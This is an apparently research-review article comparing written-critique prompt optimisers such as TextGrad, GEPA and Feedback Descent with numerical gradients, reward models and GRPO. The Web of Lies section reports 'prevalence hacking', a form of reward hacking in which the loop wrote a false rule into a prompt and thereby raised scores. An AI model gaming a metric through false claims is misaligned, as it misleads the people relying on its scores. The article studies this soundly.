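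A chain of three requests is also very short. Chen and colleagues, in their work on textual equilibrium propagation, lengthened a programming system from four calls to 20 by adding steps that tidied the code without changing what it did. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to over 32,000, roughly doubling with every four calls. When they had the feedback summarised, the share of calls that improved after receiving it fell from 36% to 5%.

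Numerical gradients can also grow or shrink out of control in deep networks, so the analogy did point to a real danger. But a numerical gradient always has one number per weight, however many layers it has passed through, and rescaling it preserves its direction. Summarising a critique can lose its point. The chain rule also divides responsibility between the steps automatically, while Huang and colleagues have to do this in words, by telling the editor that some of the feedback belongs to other components and should be ignored.

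TextGrad adds critiques by joining them end to end, which can work better than adding numbers. For the shop, one critique might recommend sending refund requests to returns and another to billing. If these were equal and opposite numbers, they would cancel and the prompt would not change. An editor that reads both critiques can write a rule that separates returned goods from double charges. It can also follow one critique and overlook the other, and no arithmetic determines which it will do. Melcer and colleagues did not test addition separately.

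The analogy is weakest when it comes to size. Melcer and colleagues point out that a critique has no defined learning rate. A critique also doesn't shrink as the error does, since a language model asked how to improve a correct answer will usually still suggest something.

In *STEVE*, critiques of correct answers mostly wasted effort, though a single one could be very harmful. One extreme example started from a prompt that scored 74.1%. An update based on a question the solver had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a question it had got right lowered accuracy to 38.5%. Over whole runs that used only correctly answered questions, with GPT-3.5 as the solver, accuracy went from 76.3% to 76.5% on grade-school maths, from 88.7% to 86.8% on a test of commonsense reasoning, and from 77.9% to 76.1% on counting objects.

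Some designers limit the edit instead of the critique. SkillOpt, which writes a document of advice for a model to consult, has a "textual learning rate" that caps the number of additions, deletions and replacements in each step. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) set the cap at four in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They ran SkillOpt with DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The selector accepted one update out of 20, and the resulting document lowered the test score by 6.2 points. Its advice was to include qualifying phrases, so the model would answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the reference answer was "8,211". A small edit to the text can have a large effect on behaviour, which a numerical learning rate is meant to prevent.

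### One hundred steps

A gradient should keep reducing the training loss. Many passes over only 30 training examples would normally cause overfitting, where accuracy on those examples keeps rising while accuracy on new ones stalls or falls.

Melcer and colleagues ran the loop for 100 steps, or ten passes through the 30 questions, five times per task. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. They then trained on wrong answers that stayed the same from pass to pass, and the loop did not learn those either. In GPQA, it never found a short instruction that would have fitted the labels, which was to find the right option and then give the next one.

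The failure to overfit is weaker evidence against the comparison with gradients than it seems, because a prompt of a few hundred words can store far less than millions of weights can. A very small numerical model might not overfit 30 examples either. But the result does rule out steady descent, since the loop made most of its progress in the first pass and then stopped improving, although there were still mistakes to learn from.

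Earlier models may have behaved differently. Yang and colleagues, working with older models in 2024, found that prompts kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues note this result and suggest that a newer model has less left to add because its first prompt is already fairly complex. *STEVE*, again with GPT-3.5 as the solver, reports that without a check on each update, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% by the twelfth step, as the editor added many special procedures to a prompt of more than 1,000 tokens.

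### A false claim that raised accuracy

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a trial in which a language model scored the answers. Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections by removing it and by using it alone, and found that the third clearly affected accuracy. That section tells the solver never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

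That is untrue. The error began in a batch where the solver had answered "unknown" to everything. For one puzzle, the scoring model labelled Raymond, Murphy and Sima all as truth-tellers, when the clues leave one of the three undetermined. The next request turned this mistake into a general statement about such puzzles, and the editor added it to the prompt, where it was in capital letters two rewrites later.

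The prompt did well because "unknown" is rarely the right answer, and the solver usually said it after giving up too soon. When an instruction almost forbids that answer, the solver gets the few undetermined puzzles wrong but gets many more of the others right. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, and it is closely related to reward hacking. On a test with more undetermined puzzles, the same instruction would lower the score.

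Accurate feedback led to lower scores. When the critic had the real labels, it had to allow for puzzles whose answer was "unknown", so the resulting prompts usually gave milder advice, such as trying several approaches first. The solver often followed this advice only partway and still gave up.

The outcome alone doesn't refute the analogy, because a numerical classifier trained on false but definite labels would also answer "unknown" less often. The way the outcome came about is harder to reconcile with a gradient. In a single step, one false remark about one puzzle became a rule for all puzzles, and it worked because it happened to counteract a harmful tendency in the solver.

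### More candidates or better protection?

Validation greatly improved the results in some of the Web of Lies trials where a language model did the scoring. It could have helped by rejecting edits that made the prompt worse, or by giving the loop more attempts at finding a very good prompt. To separate these two effects, Melcer and colleagues ran 40 new trials without validation and 15 at each setting from one to five candidates per batch.

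With one candidate, validation can only accept or reject the edit, and this was not significantly better than accepting every edit (p = 0.44). With five candidates, the improvement was significant (p = 0.0014). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates, though the correlation was weak. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from having more prompts to choose from, and a critique seems to act more as a source of varied proposals than as a reliable direction for improving the prompt.

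Melcer and colleagues avoid generalising from one task. The 100-step runs did not end with an excellent prompt, although they should have had plenty of chances to find one if extra attempts were all that mattered. Some of them may have found good prompts and then overwritten them.

### What the prompts learn

Melcer and colleagues think that the loop mostly learns what applies to the whole task, such as the answer format, the value of reasoning step by step, or the need to finish within a length limit, and seldom learns from the content of a particular question. This would explain why wrong labels did so little damage, since a wrong label on a chemistry question doesn't mislead the loop about how long the solver's answer should be.

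Giummarra and colleagues used GEPA, in which a language model reads complete attempts with feedback on them and proposes a revised prompt. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the one-line starting prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box. GEPA's prompt raised accuracy on 250 test problems from 85.2% to 90.8%.

They then examined every problem whose result had changed. Eighteen went from wrong to right. In 12 of these, the model had originally reached its 4,096-token limit without giving a boxed answer that the scorer could read. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one but written differently, for example 106 instead of 106°. Four problems went from right to wrong, three of them because the answer was now missing or cut off.

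None of the 18 shows the new prompt correcting faulty mathematics, though nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the 12 missing answers. The prompt tells the model to output only the boxed answer, prefer exact values to decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in the scorer's format. Answering before the limit is a real improvement for users, but the gain of 5.6 points is not evidence of better mathematics.

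A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 82.8% to 90.4% with its own GEPA prompt. Giummarra and colleagues do not attribute this gain to format. Failed requests don't explain it either, since almost every request returned a response under both prompts. The new prompt included rules about boxed answers and exact forms, along with advice to avoid exhaustive searches and verify the result. Which of these instructions produced the additional correct answers cannot be determined from the records. On HotpotQA, where the one-line prompt was already strong, GEPA's search for a better prompt for the same model ended with the original being selected.

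Instructions about form appear in other studies too. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that examined a weaker model's mistakes before editing its prompt. The most common fault was wordiness, and telling the model to answer with the "minimum phrase" brought accuracy to 66.0%. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that searching for better prompts did not significantly improve the accuracy of frontier reasoning models. It argues that such a search can correct how a model carries out a task but can't supply missing knowledge. All six of its optimisation methods tied in a test of 190 problems.

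*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) is a larger survey of edits, with less clear-cut results. It covers nearly 20,000 before-and-after comparisons from three optimisers, including TextGrad and GEPA, but its main analysis uses only the 2,095 from DSPy. Out of 60 combinations of edit type and task type, only two showed associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, both on tasks that require a sequence of operations. Adding instructions for the model to monitor its reasoning was associated with a gain of about six points, and adding redundant material with a loss of about six. Optimisers usually make several changes at once, so neither figure shows the effect of a single change. Still, the first result supports the idea that much of the improvement comes from general advice about method.

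### What does the correcting?

The prompts in Melcer and colleagues' loop improved even though almost all the labels were wrong, which suggests that something other than the labels drove the improvement. Similarly, if the thermostat from the background section had a sensor that reported random temperatures and the room still settled at 20 degrees, we would conclude that something other than the sensor was controlling the heat.

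Selection cannot explain the gain in the trials without validation, since those trials had no selection step. Part of the gain comes from the model's existing knowledge of how to write a good prompt, as the blind rewriting showed. The solver's outputs probably explain more of it. A critic can see that an answer breaks off in the middle or that the solver has given up, even when the label is wrong, so its feedback on these faults still points in the right direction and the loop can correct them. For errors of content, such as choosing the wrong chemical compound, a wrong label should make the feedback point in the wrong direction, but the loop seems to learn little from those errors anyway.

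When prompts are selected by score, labels can produce much of the improvement without any written critique. Bohe Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a method that shows a language model a few random labelled examples, asks it for a prompt, and keeps the prompt that scores best on validation questions. Averaged over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, the method scored 61.1%, the same as GEPA, compared with 50.2% for the starting prompts. It also needed fewer than half as many runs as GEPA. These results come from single trials with different budgets, so the tie is approximate.

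### The case for the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that Melcer and colleagues chose tasks on which the model could learn little from the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often work out the answers to logic, arithmetic and science questions for itself, and a critic that can tell a label is wrong may ignore it. In the shop example, however, whether a courier collection belongs under delivery or returns is the shop's own decision, which a model can't work out by reasoning. If the shop's labels were wrong, the critic would have no grounds for doubting them, and the editor would write false rules into the prompt.

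*PrefPO* (2026) offers some support. In its loop, one model picks the better of two prompts and another rewrites a prompt. When the models had labels, the share of rewritten prompts that beat the originals rose from 57% with five examples to 89% with 50. Without labels, on a task about what a pronoun refers to, the share stayed between 32% and 47%, and the average rewrite made the prompt worse. Labels clearly mattered here, but the experiment removed them instead of falsifying them, and those two changes had quite different effects on Web of Lies.

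*STEVE* also indicates that critiques depend on the error in some way, since they help after a mistake and do nothing useful after a success. In its ablation table, learning only from mistakes, without STEVE's check on each update, scored 1.6 points higher than learning from all examples on grade-school maths, 1.4 higher on commonsense reasoning and 5.1 higher on counting objects. The all-examples figures are identical to those for ordinary TextGrad, so they probably come from the same runs and also exclude the check.

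This is hard to reconcile with the wrong-label experiment. False labels make correct answers look like mistakes, so Melcer and colleagues' critic must often have criticised correct answers, which by STEVE's account should have made the prompts worse. The difference may lie in the models, since GPT-3.5 is much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more easily confused by a bad instruction. It may also lie in what the critic was asked to do. A critic told that an answer is wrong could give sound general advice, such as checking each step, while one asked to improve a correct answer may invent a fault. Running STEVE's experiment with false labels would help decide between these explanations.

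Gradients can also tolerate some wrong labels, at least for a while, so a critique's tolerance of them does not rule out that it behaves like a gradient. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to change a model's weights. It finds that early in training, correct answers can become more likely even on mislabelled questions, because what the model learns from some questions carries over to others. This effect offers less protection when almost no correct labels remain, as in Melcer and colleagues' trials.

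Critiques also seem worthwhile on some kinds of task. In Chen's comparison, GEPA beat the method without critiques by 65.0% to 59.0% on HotpotQA and by 64.2% to 59.5% on a set of maths problems. Six times the budget narrowed the HotpotQA gap to 1.3 points. HotpotQA involves several steps of searching and reading, so knowing which step failed should help, although GEPA differs from the simpler method in other ways too. *STEVE* reports that, with the newer GPT-5.4 mini as the solver, TextGrad raised accuracy on a hard object-counting task from 18% to 44%, while ProTeGi's critiques raised it only to 20%.

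## Written critiques compared with reward models and numerical gradients

A written critique can be useful feedback even if it doesn't behave like a gradient. The usual argument for critiques is that a sentence can name the cause of a mistake, which a score cannot. How useful this is depends on the alternatives, and one of the shop's mistakes is enough to compare them. A customer has sent shoes back and has not received a refund. The solver answers "billing", but the staff label is "returns".

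### Three kinds of feedback on one wrong answer

To compute a numerical gradient, the shop needs the solver's weights and the correct answer. Suppose the solver gives "billing" a probability of 60%, "returns" 20%, and "delivery" and "other" 10% each. The standard loss for such a choice is minus the logarithm of the correct category's probability, here $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. The solver gets its probabilities from a raw score for each category. The derivative of the loss with respect to a raw score is the category's probability, minus 1 if the category is the correct one:

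$$\text{billing } 0.6, \quad \text{delivery } 0.1, \quad \text{returns } {-0.8}, \quad \text{other } 0.1.$$

Gradient descent therefore raises the score for returns and lowers the others, billing the most. Backpropagation turns these four numbers into one number for each weight. The numbers are exact, but they contain no reason why the message belongs under returns. If the label were wrong, they would be just as exact, but training on them would change the weights in the wrong direction.

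Gradient descent can also train part of the input while the weights stay fixed. A model converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The shop could put 20 extra vectors in front of every message and adjust their numbers by gradient descent. These learned prompt vectors, or soft tokens, need not match real words, so nobody can read them as instructions. Training them also requires access to a model's internal gradients or parameters, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (2025) points out.

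A score needs less access. A program that compares "billing" with the staff label returns 0, and it only has to see the answer. Where no label exists, a reward model can supply the score. Developers usually train one on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

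If "returns" scores 1.5 and "billing" 0.5, the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer "returns".

The shop can use scores to choose between prompts. With access to the weights, it can also use them for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The solver answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

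$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

If 3 of 12 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and GRPO adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these advantages. It also follows a numerical gradient, but estimates it by trial and error. When all 12 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

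A written critique might be "The prompt has no rule for refunds on returned goods." The critic needs only the text of the prompt, message and answer, plus whatever it knows about the correct result.

| | Numerical gradient | Score from a checker or reward model | Written critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The solver's weights and a correct answer | The solver's answers, and its weights if the score will train it | The solver's prompt and answers |
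| Contents | A direction and size for every weight | One number | A suspected cause, often with a remedy |
| What changes | Weights or learned prompt vectors | Weights, or the choice between prompts | Readable text |
| Main cost | Hardware and memory for training | Many scored attempts | Model calls for writing, and runs to test the edits |
| Typical errors | Wrong labels; too close a fit to the training examples | High scores for bad answers | The wrong cause; a general rule drawn from one case |

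Readable text can also be transferred between models, whereas learned vectors are tied to the model that produced them. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with the small open model Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%.

### The argument from information

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, argue that reinforcement learning wastes most of what an evaluator could report. Their case rests on four premises:

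1. A verdict of pass or fail contains at most one bit of information.
2. The evaluator often has much more information than the verdict.
3. A written critique can pass this information on.
4. A language model can turn the critique into an edit that tends to help.

If all four hold, a loop with critiques should need fewer attempts than one with verdicts alone.

The one-bit limit is a matter of arithmetic. If an answer passes with probability $p$, the verdict contains on average

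$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This equals 1 when passes and failures are equally common, but falls to 0.47 when 90% of answers pass and to 0.08 when 1% do. Finer scores can contain more. A mark out of five has at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a blog post about the same work, illustrates the loss with a cake. The judge likes the ganache and wants more cherries, but records only "4/5", so the baker has to find out about the cherries by baking more cakes. A more technical example compares two candidate drug molecules with total scores of 5.04 and 4.24. A breakdown of the scores shows that the higher-scoring molecule binds to the target protein more weakly because it lacks a chemical group found in the other. A chemist could then propose adding that group, which the totals alone would give no reason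 to try.

In both examples, the evaluator has information about the outcome. The judge has tasted the cake, and chemistry software has measured the molecules. The argument does not apply to a critic without such information, however long its critiques are. If the shop's critic is told only that "billing" was wrong, three categories remain, and anything it writes about them comes from the model's existing knowledge or guesses. The staff label identifies the right category, and a note from the staff explaining their returns policy would add more information.

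The argument is also stronger against scores than against gradients. An ordinary gradient is computed from the label itself, which contains two bits if there are four equally likely categories. That is more information than a pass or fail provides, though it still leaves out the staff's explanation.

*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the outside information is easy to identify. The task is to sort banking customers' messages into 12 categories, much as the shop sorts its messages into four, but the category names appear only in the feedback on errors. An optimiser that doesn't copy those names into the prompt loses them. A simple loop that repeatedly edited its best prompt initially scored 37.2%, against 66.4% for GEPA, and the paper attributes the gap to how well the prompts retained facts. GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the editor to record specialised facts about the task,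 since the solver may not have them later.

### What the theory assumes

Lee and colleagues support the argument with a mathematical model. They represent a text as a point $z$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each independent way in which texts can vary, and its quality as a function $r(z)$. An edit moves the point in a direction $v$. On average this direction is $\alpha$ times the true gradient of quality, with $\alpha$ greater than zero, and $\sigma$ limits the random error around that average. If the quality function is smooth and has no false peaks, the expected gap to the best possible quality shrinks at every step by a factor of at least

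$$1-\frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)},$$

where $L$ and $\mu$ describe how sharply and how gently the landscape can curve. Take a perfectly round hill, with $\mu = L$, and critiques whose random error is three times as large as their useful part, with $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma=3$. The factor is 0.9, so each edit removes a tenth of the remaining gap and 44 edits remove 99% of it. The number of dimensions makes no difference.

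Picking the best of $N$ random points is much slower, since the gap shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With 100 dimensions, halving the gap takes $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as many points.

The formula depends on $\alpha$ being positive, which an experiment would have to establish. The proof shows only that if critiques point towards higher scores on average, following them raises the score. In the 100-step runs by Melcer and colleagues, accuracy on the training questions stopped rising after the first pass, which does not look like a gap that keeps shrinking by a fixed share.

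The comparison also favours critiques because the alternatives are weak. The proofs cover only random points and exhaustive grids, but a search that makes small changes and keeps those that help can do much better. On a smooth objective with a single peak, the number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of exponentially. Critiques can also lose their advantage when they give less information. An appendix by Lee and colleagues considers feedback that covers one randomly chosen dimension at a time, and the number of queries again grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A critique that finds one missing rule in a prompt is arguably closer to this case. Lee and colleagues describe their propositions as highly idealised.

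### Feedback Descent's results

The Feedback Descent method keeps a single best text. An editor proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares the two, returning a preference and an explanation. Explanations accumulate until a new version wins. The method then replaces the old best text with the new one and clears the accumulated explanations.

For prompts, the evaluator sorts labelled training examples by whether the old prompt, the new prompt, both or neither got them right. A language model then suggests what the examples in each group have in common, and a statistical test discards suggestions that don't fit the results. This is stricter than ProTeGi's procedure, which passes every critique to the editor as fact, although the threshold of $p<0.1$ still lets some accidental patterns through.

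Feedback Descent and GEPA performed about equally on four benchmarks from the GEPA experiments. With Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4% and GEPA 61.3%; with GPT-4.1 mini, they averaged 66.6% and 67.0%. Feedback Descent was clearly better at finding documents for fact-checking and, with GPT-4.1 mini, clearly worse at a privacy task. *Feedback Descent* described the method as outperforming GEPA in the abstract of its first version, but as matching the state of the art in the later conference abstract.

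The results on drug molecules are stronger. Over 1,000 steps, Feedback Descent scored higher than every other method tested on all six target proteins. On one protein, it scored 10.2, compared with 8.3 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method. According to Stanford AI Lab, Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT. REINVENT learns from the score alone, while Feedback Descent also received measured chemical properties, comparisons with known compounds and database facts about the protein. The experiment therefore shows that this extra information helps a language model, but not how much of the benefit comes from presenting it in words.

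TextGrad uses written feedback, as Feedback Descent does, but it did worse on all six proteins than REINVENT, which learns from scores. Lee and colleagues think this is because TextGrad considers only the latest molecule, while Feedback Descent also uses earlier feedback.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is based on the same idea, that a written record contains more information than its final score. It divides the labelled examples into a feedback set, which the critic learns from, and a validation set, which it uses only for scoring. The pool of candidates starts with a single prompt. Each round goes as follows.

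1. **Choose a parent.** GEPA draws one prompt from the pool, by a rule explained below. If the application has several prompts, it takes turns choosing which to edit.
2. **Sample runs.** The solver uses the parent on three examples from the feedback set. GEPA records its reasoning, its answers, their scores and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
3. **Reflect and edit.** A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. One request covers both the critic's and the editor's work.
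4. **Test on the minibatch.** The solver tries the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the prompt.
5. **Score on the validation set.** A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA records its score on every validation example.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. The three-example test takes little compute but is unreliable. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a new prompt can beat its parent on the minibatch and still do no better on the full validation set.

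The rule for choosing parents uses a Pareto set, which contains the prompts that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Suppose the shop has four prompts and scores each on four messages, with 1 for a correct answer.

| Prompt | Refund for returned shoes | Double charge | Courier collection | Missing replacement | Average |
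|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Prompt A dominates C and D but not B, which is the only prompt that handles the missing replacement, so the Pareto set is A and B. GEPA weights each prompt in the set by the number of examples on which it gets the best score, counting ties. A has three such examples and B has two, so GEPA picks A as the parent 60% of the time and B 40%. A search that always edited the best prompt would never return to B and might never find B's rule about replacements.

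Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen3-8B on four tasks. GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points with Pareto selection, by 6.1 when it always edited the best prompt, and by 5.1 with a beam of four like ProTeGi's.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, again using Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA and HoVer both require searching through several documents, in HoVer's case to check a claim. PUPA requires getting help from an untrusted model without revealing the user's personal details. IFBench tests whether the model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times, and the other two tasks are mathematics. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, where a run is one scored attempt at one example.

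| Task | Starting prompt (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's runs | Feedback available to GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | Relevant documents still missing |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | Correct documents found and missing |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | Separate scores for quality and privacy |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | Constraints met and broken |
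| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | Score against the correct answer |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | Score against the correct answer |

GEPA averaged 54.9% and GRPO 48.9%. The widely repeated claim that GEPA is 6% better on average comes from this difference, which is 6 percentage points. An early abstract gave the largest gain as 20%, but the published abstract gives 19 points, which matches the gain on HotpotQA.

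The claim of "up to 35 times fewer" runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. The search continued after that because there was no way to tell in advance that it wouldn't find a better one. Counting all runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO. IFBench is also an odd task for measuring efficiency, because GRPO ended with a lower score than the starting prompt and GEPA gained only 1.7 points, or five of the 294 test examples.

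Most of GEPA's runs were for validation, which produces scores but no critiques. Agrawal and colleagues count only 79 to 737 runs on the feedback examples before GEPA reached its best prompts. As in TextGrad, labels were used much more to select prompts than to criticise them.

GEPA's largest leads over GRPO, 19 and 14 points, came on the two tasks where the feedback named the missing documents. On the mathematics tasks, where the feedback had much less to add to a score, GEPA led by 0.7 points on one and trailed by 6 on the other. This pattern is what the information argument predicts. It also shows where the information came from, because a program can list missing documents only if the dataset records which documents are relevant. (Searching through documents may suit prompt optimisation for other reasons too, and two tasks can't separate these explanations.)

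GEPA received detailed feedback and rewrote prompts, while GRPO received a single score and changed weights, so isolating the effect of the feedback would require running GEPA with scores alone. GRPO also may not have been at its best, since 24,000 runs improved HotpotQA by only one point. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand, and they found a similar gap on HoVer when GRPO updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. But they note that other projects have used hundreds of thousands of runs. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns faster when runs are limited, but weaker evidence about which method would eventually perform better.

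### Simpler searches, and tasks where prompts fall short

Several studies from 2026 matched GEPA's results with simpler methods. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen removed the critiques and tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini. With Qwen3-8B, the simpler method averaged 62.1% and GEPA 62.5%. On PUPA with GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 94.1% against GEPA's 90.1%, with prompts a quarter as long. GEPA's prompt for that task included special cases from its training runs that didn't carry over to the test questions.

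Chen also examined StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. Freezing this model and keeping its best prompts matched the trained model's accuracy on classification tasks to within half a point, at about a third of the cost. Training still improved results by 2.3 points on open-ended generation and by 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge. Much of the benefit of using scores, as with critiques, therefore came from generating many prompts and testing them.

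Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, kept the feedback and removed the Pareto set. In their method, a teacher model repeatedly revises a single prompt after reading the results of its runs. It matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. Agrawal and colleagues found that Pareto selection scored about six points higher than always editing the best prompt. The two results seem to conflict, but Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a weak model by current standards. A weak editor makes more bad edits, so keeping alternative prompts helps more.

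*The Optimizer Is the Agent* lets a model run the whole search, deciding what to test and when to go back to an earlier prompt. With the same number of solver calls, its agent beat GEPA on all four prompt tasks, by 1.3 to 1.8 points on three of them and by 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line software tasks. The agent still reads and diagnoses failures, so this result is evidence against GEPA's fixed procedure, not against written diagnosis.

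Critiques can also misdirect a search. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 as GEPA worked through two sets of tasks. The additions were lessons named after individual tasks, and the prompt optimised on the first set transferred badly to the second. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for grade-school maths, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. From the same prompt, a method that tested several possible causes of failure separately before rewriting, and sometimes restarted at random, reached 87.6%. The solver could evidently do the task, and GEPA's reflections had failed to find the fault in the prompt.

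Other tasks call for changes to the weights. GRPO was better than prompt optimisation on some of Chang and Chen's interactive games. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B's play in games. The model's rating rose but stayed well below that of a simple program that looks one move ahead. Its play also became much more repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The paper concludes that the model needs better knowledge of the game, and that this requires direct changes to its weights. *On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* combines the two approaches. It finds prompts with GEPA and then trains the model to behave as if it had them, which worked better than GEPA alone.

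### Scores that a model gives itself

Both scores and written critiques can come from outside evidence or from a model's self-assessment, though discussions of this subject often pair scores with outside evidence and critiques with self-assessment. GEPA's written feedback on HotpotQA comes from labels. When GPT-4o criticised its own answer about drying shirts, the written feedback came from the model.

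A language model can also supply the scores. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers and picks the less harmful one according to a list of written principles. Its choices then help to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. People write the principles but no longer compare the answers for harmfulness themselves. In self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2024, the same model writes several answers to a question and marks each out of five. The model is then trained to favour answers like the ones it marked highest, and the cycle repeats.

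Recent search methods do the same without changing any weights. In *Duel-Evolve*, a model compares pairs of its own candidate answers. The method estimates a quality score for each answer from these noisy preferences, using the same formula as a reward model, and chooses which answers to develop further. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, replaced the score at each step of a search over prompts and code with a comparison between the old version and the new one. This matched or outperformed the fully scored search in most settings tested.

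An ordinary reward model falls between outside evidence and self-assessment. It is trained on real human judgements, but its score for a new answer is a prediction of what people would think, and optimising against that prediction can make it less accurate. A critique from a model that has read human explanations also falls between the two. Both kinds of feedback rely on evidence collected earlier, about other answers, to reflect the real error.

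## What a model can and cannot learn from judging its own answers

In the shop's run of ProTeGi, staff labels identified the 16 mistakes, and the critic only had to explain them. Without labels, the critic also has to find them. Researchers have mostly studied this problem on single answers, with a model reviewing and revising its own answer without outside evidence. They call this intrinsic self-correction. The findings matter for prompts too, because a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can give the editor little useful feedback.

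### Why a second look can help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions. Checking the proposed answer "81 and 99" takes one multiplication, which gives 8,019, so the answer is wrong. (The right numbers are 83 and 97.)

A language model writes its answer one word at a time, so an early mistake affects everything after it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer is likely to be wrong too. A model criticising a finished answer can read the whole answer and begin a new line of reasoning.

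A model seems more likely to correct an error in a message it is given than one in the reply it is writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to add 1 and 1. When "The answer is 3" was planted in its own reply, the model ended the reply without a correction. When the same sentence was in the user's message, it objected that the answer is 2, so the earlier failure was not due to a lack of knowledge. Prompt optimisers usually quote the solver's answers to the critic in a new request, which is closer to the second case.

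### What a critique cannot add

The argument against self-critique starts from what goes into the critique. Let $X$ be the question, $M$ the model's weights, $Y$ the correct answer and $C$ the critique. The model produces $C$ from $X$ and $M$, plus some random numbers that help it choose between words. It also reads its first answer, but that came from the same ingredients. For anyone who already has $X$ and $M$, then, the critique contains no further information about the correct answer:

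$$I(Y;\,C \mid X, M) = 0.$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information in them. Lee and colleagues argue that critiques contain more information than scores, but they assume an evaluator with outside information, so the limit still applies to a model that judges its own answers.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and ask why self-improvement sometimes works anyway. They propose that a model can have hidden knowledge, which is stored in its weights but hard to extract. The theorem limits a critique to what the question and the weights together determine, but the first answer may have used only a small part of that. For example, if a model wrongly gives the factors of 8,051 as 81 and 99, correcting the mistake takes more computation but no more evidence, because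 the number determines its factors.

By contrast, the critic can only guess the shop's filing rules, however long it reasons, because they can't be inferred from the customer's message or the weights of a general-purpose model.

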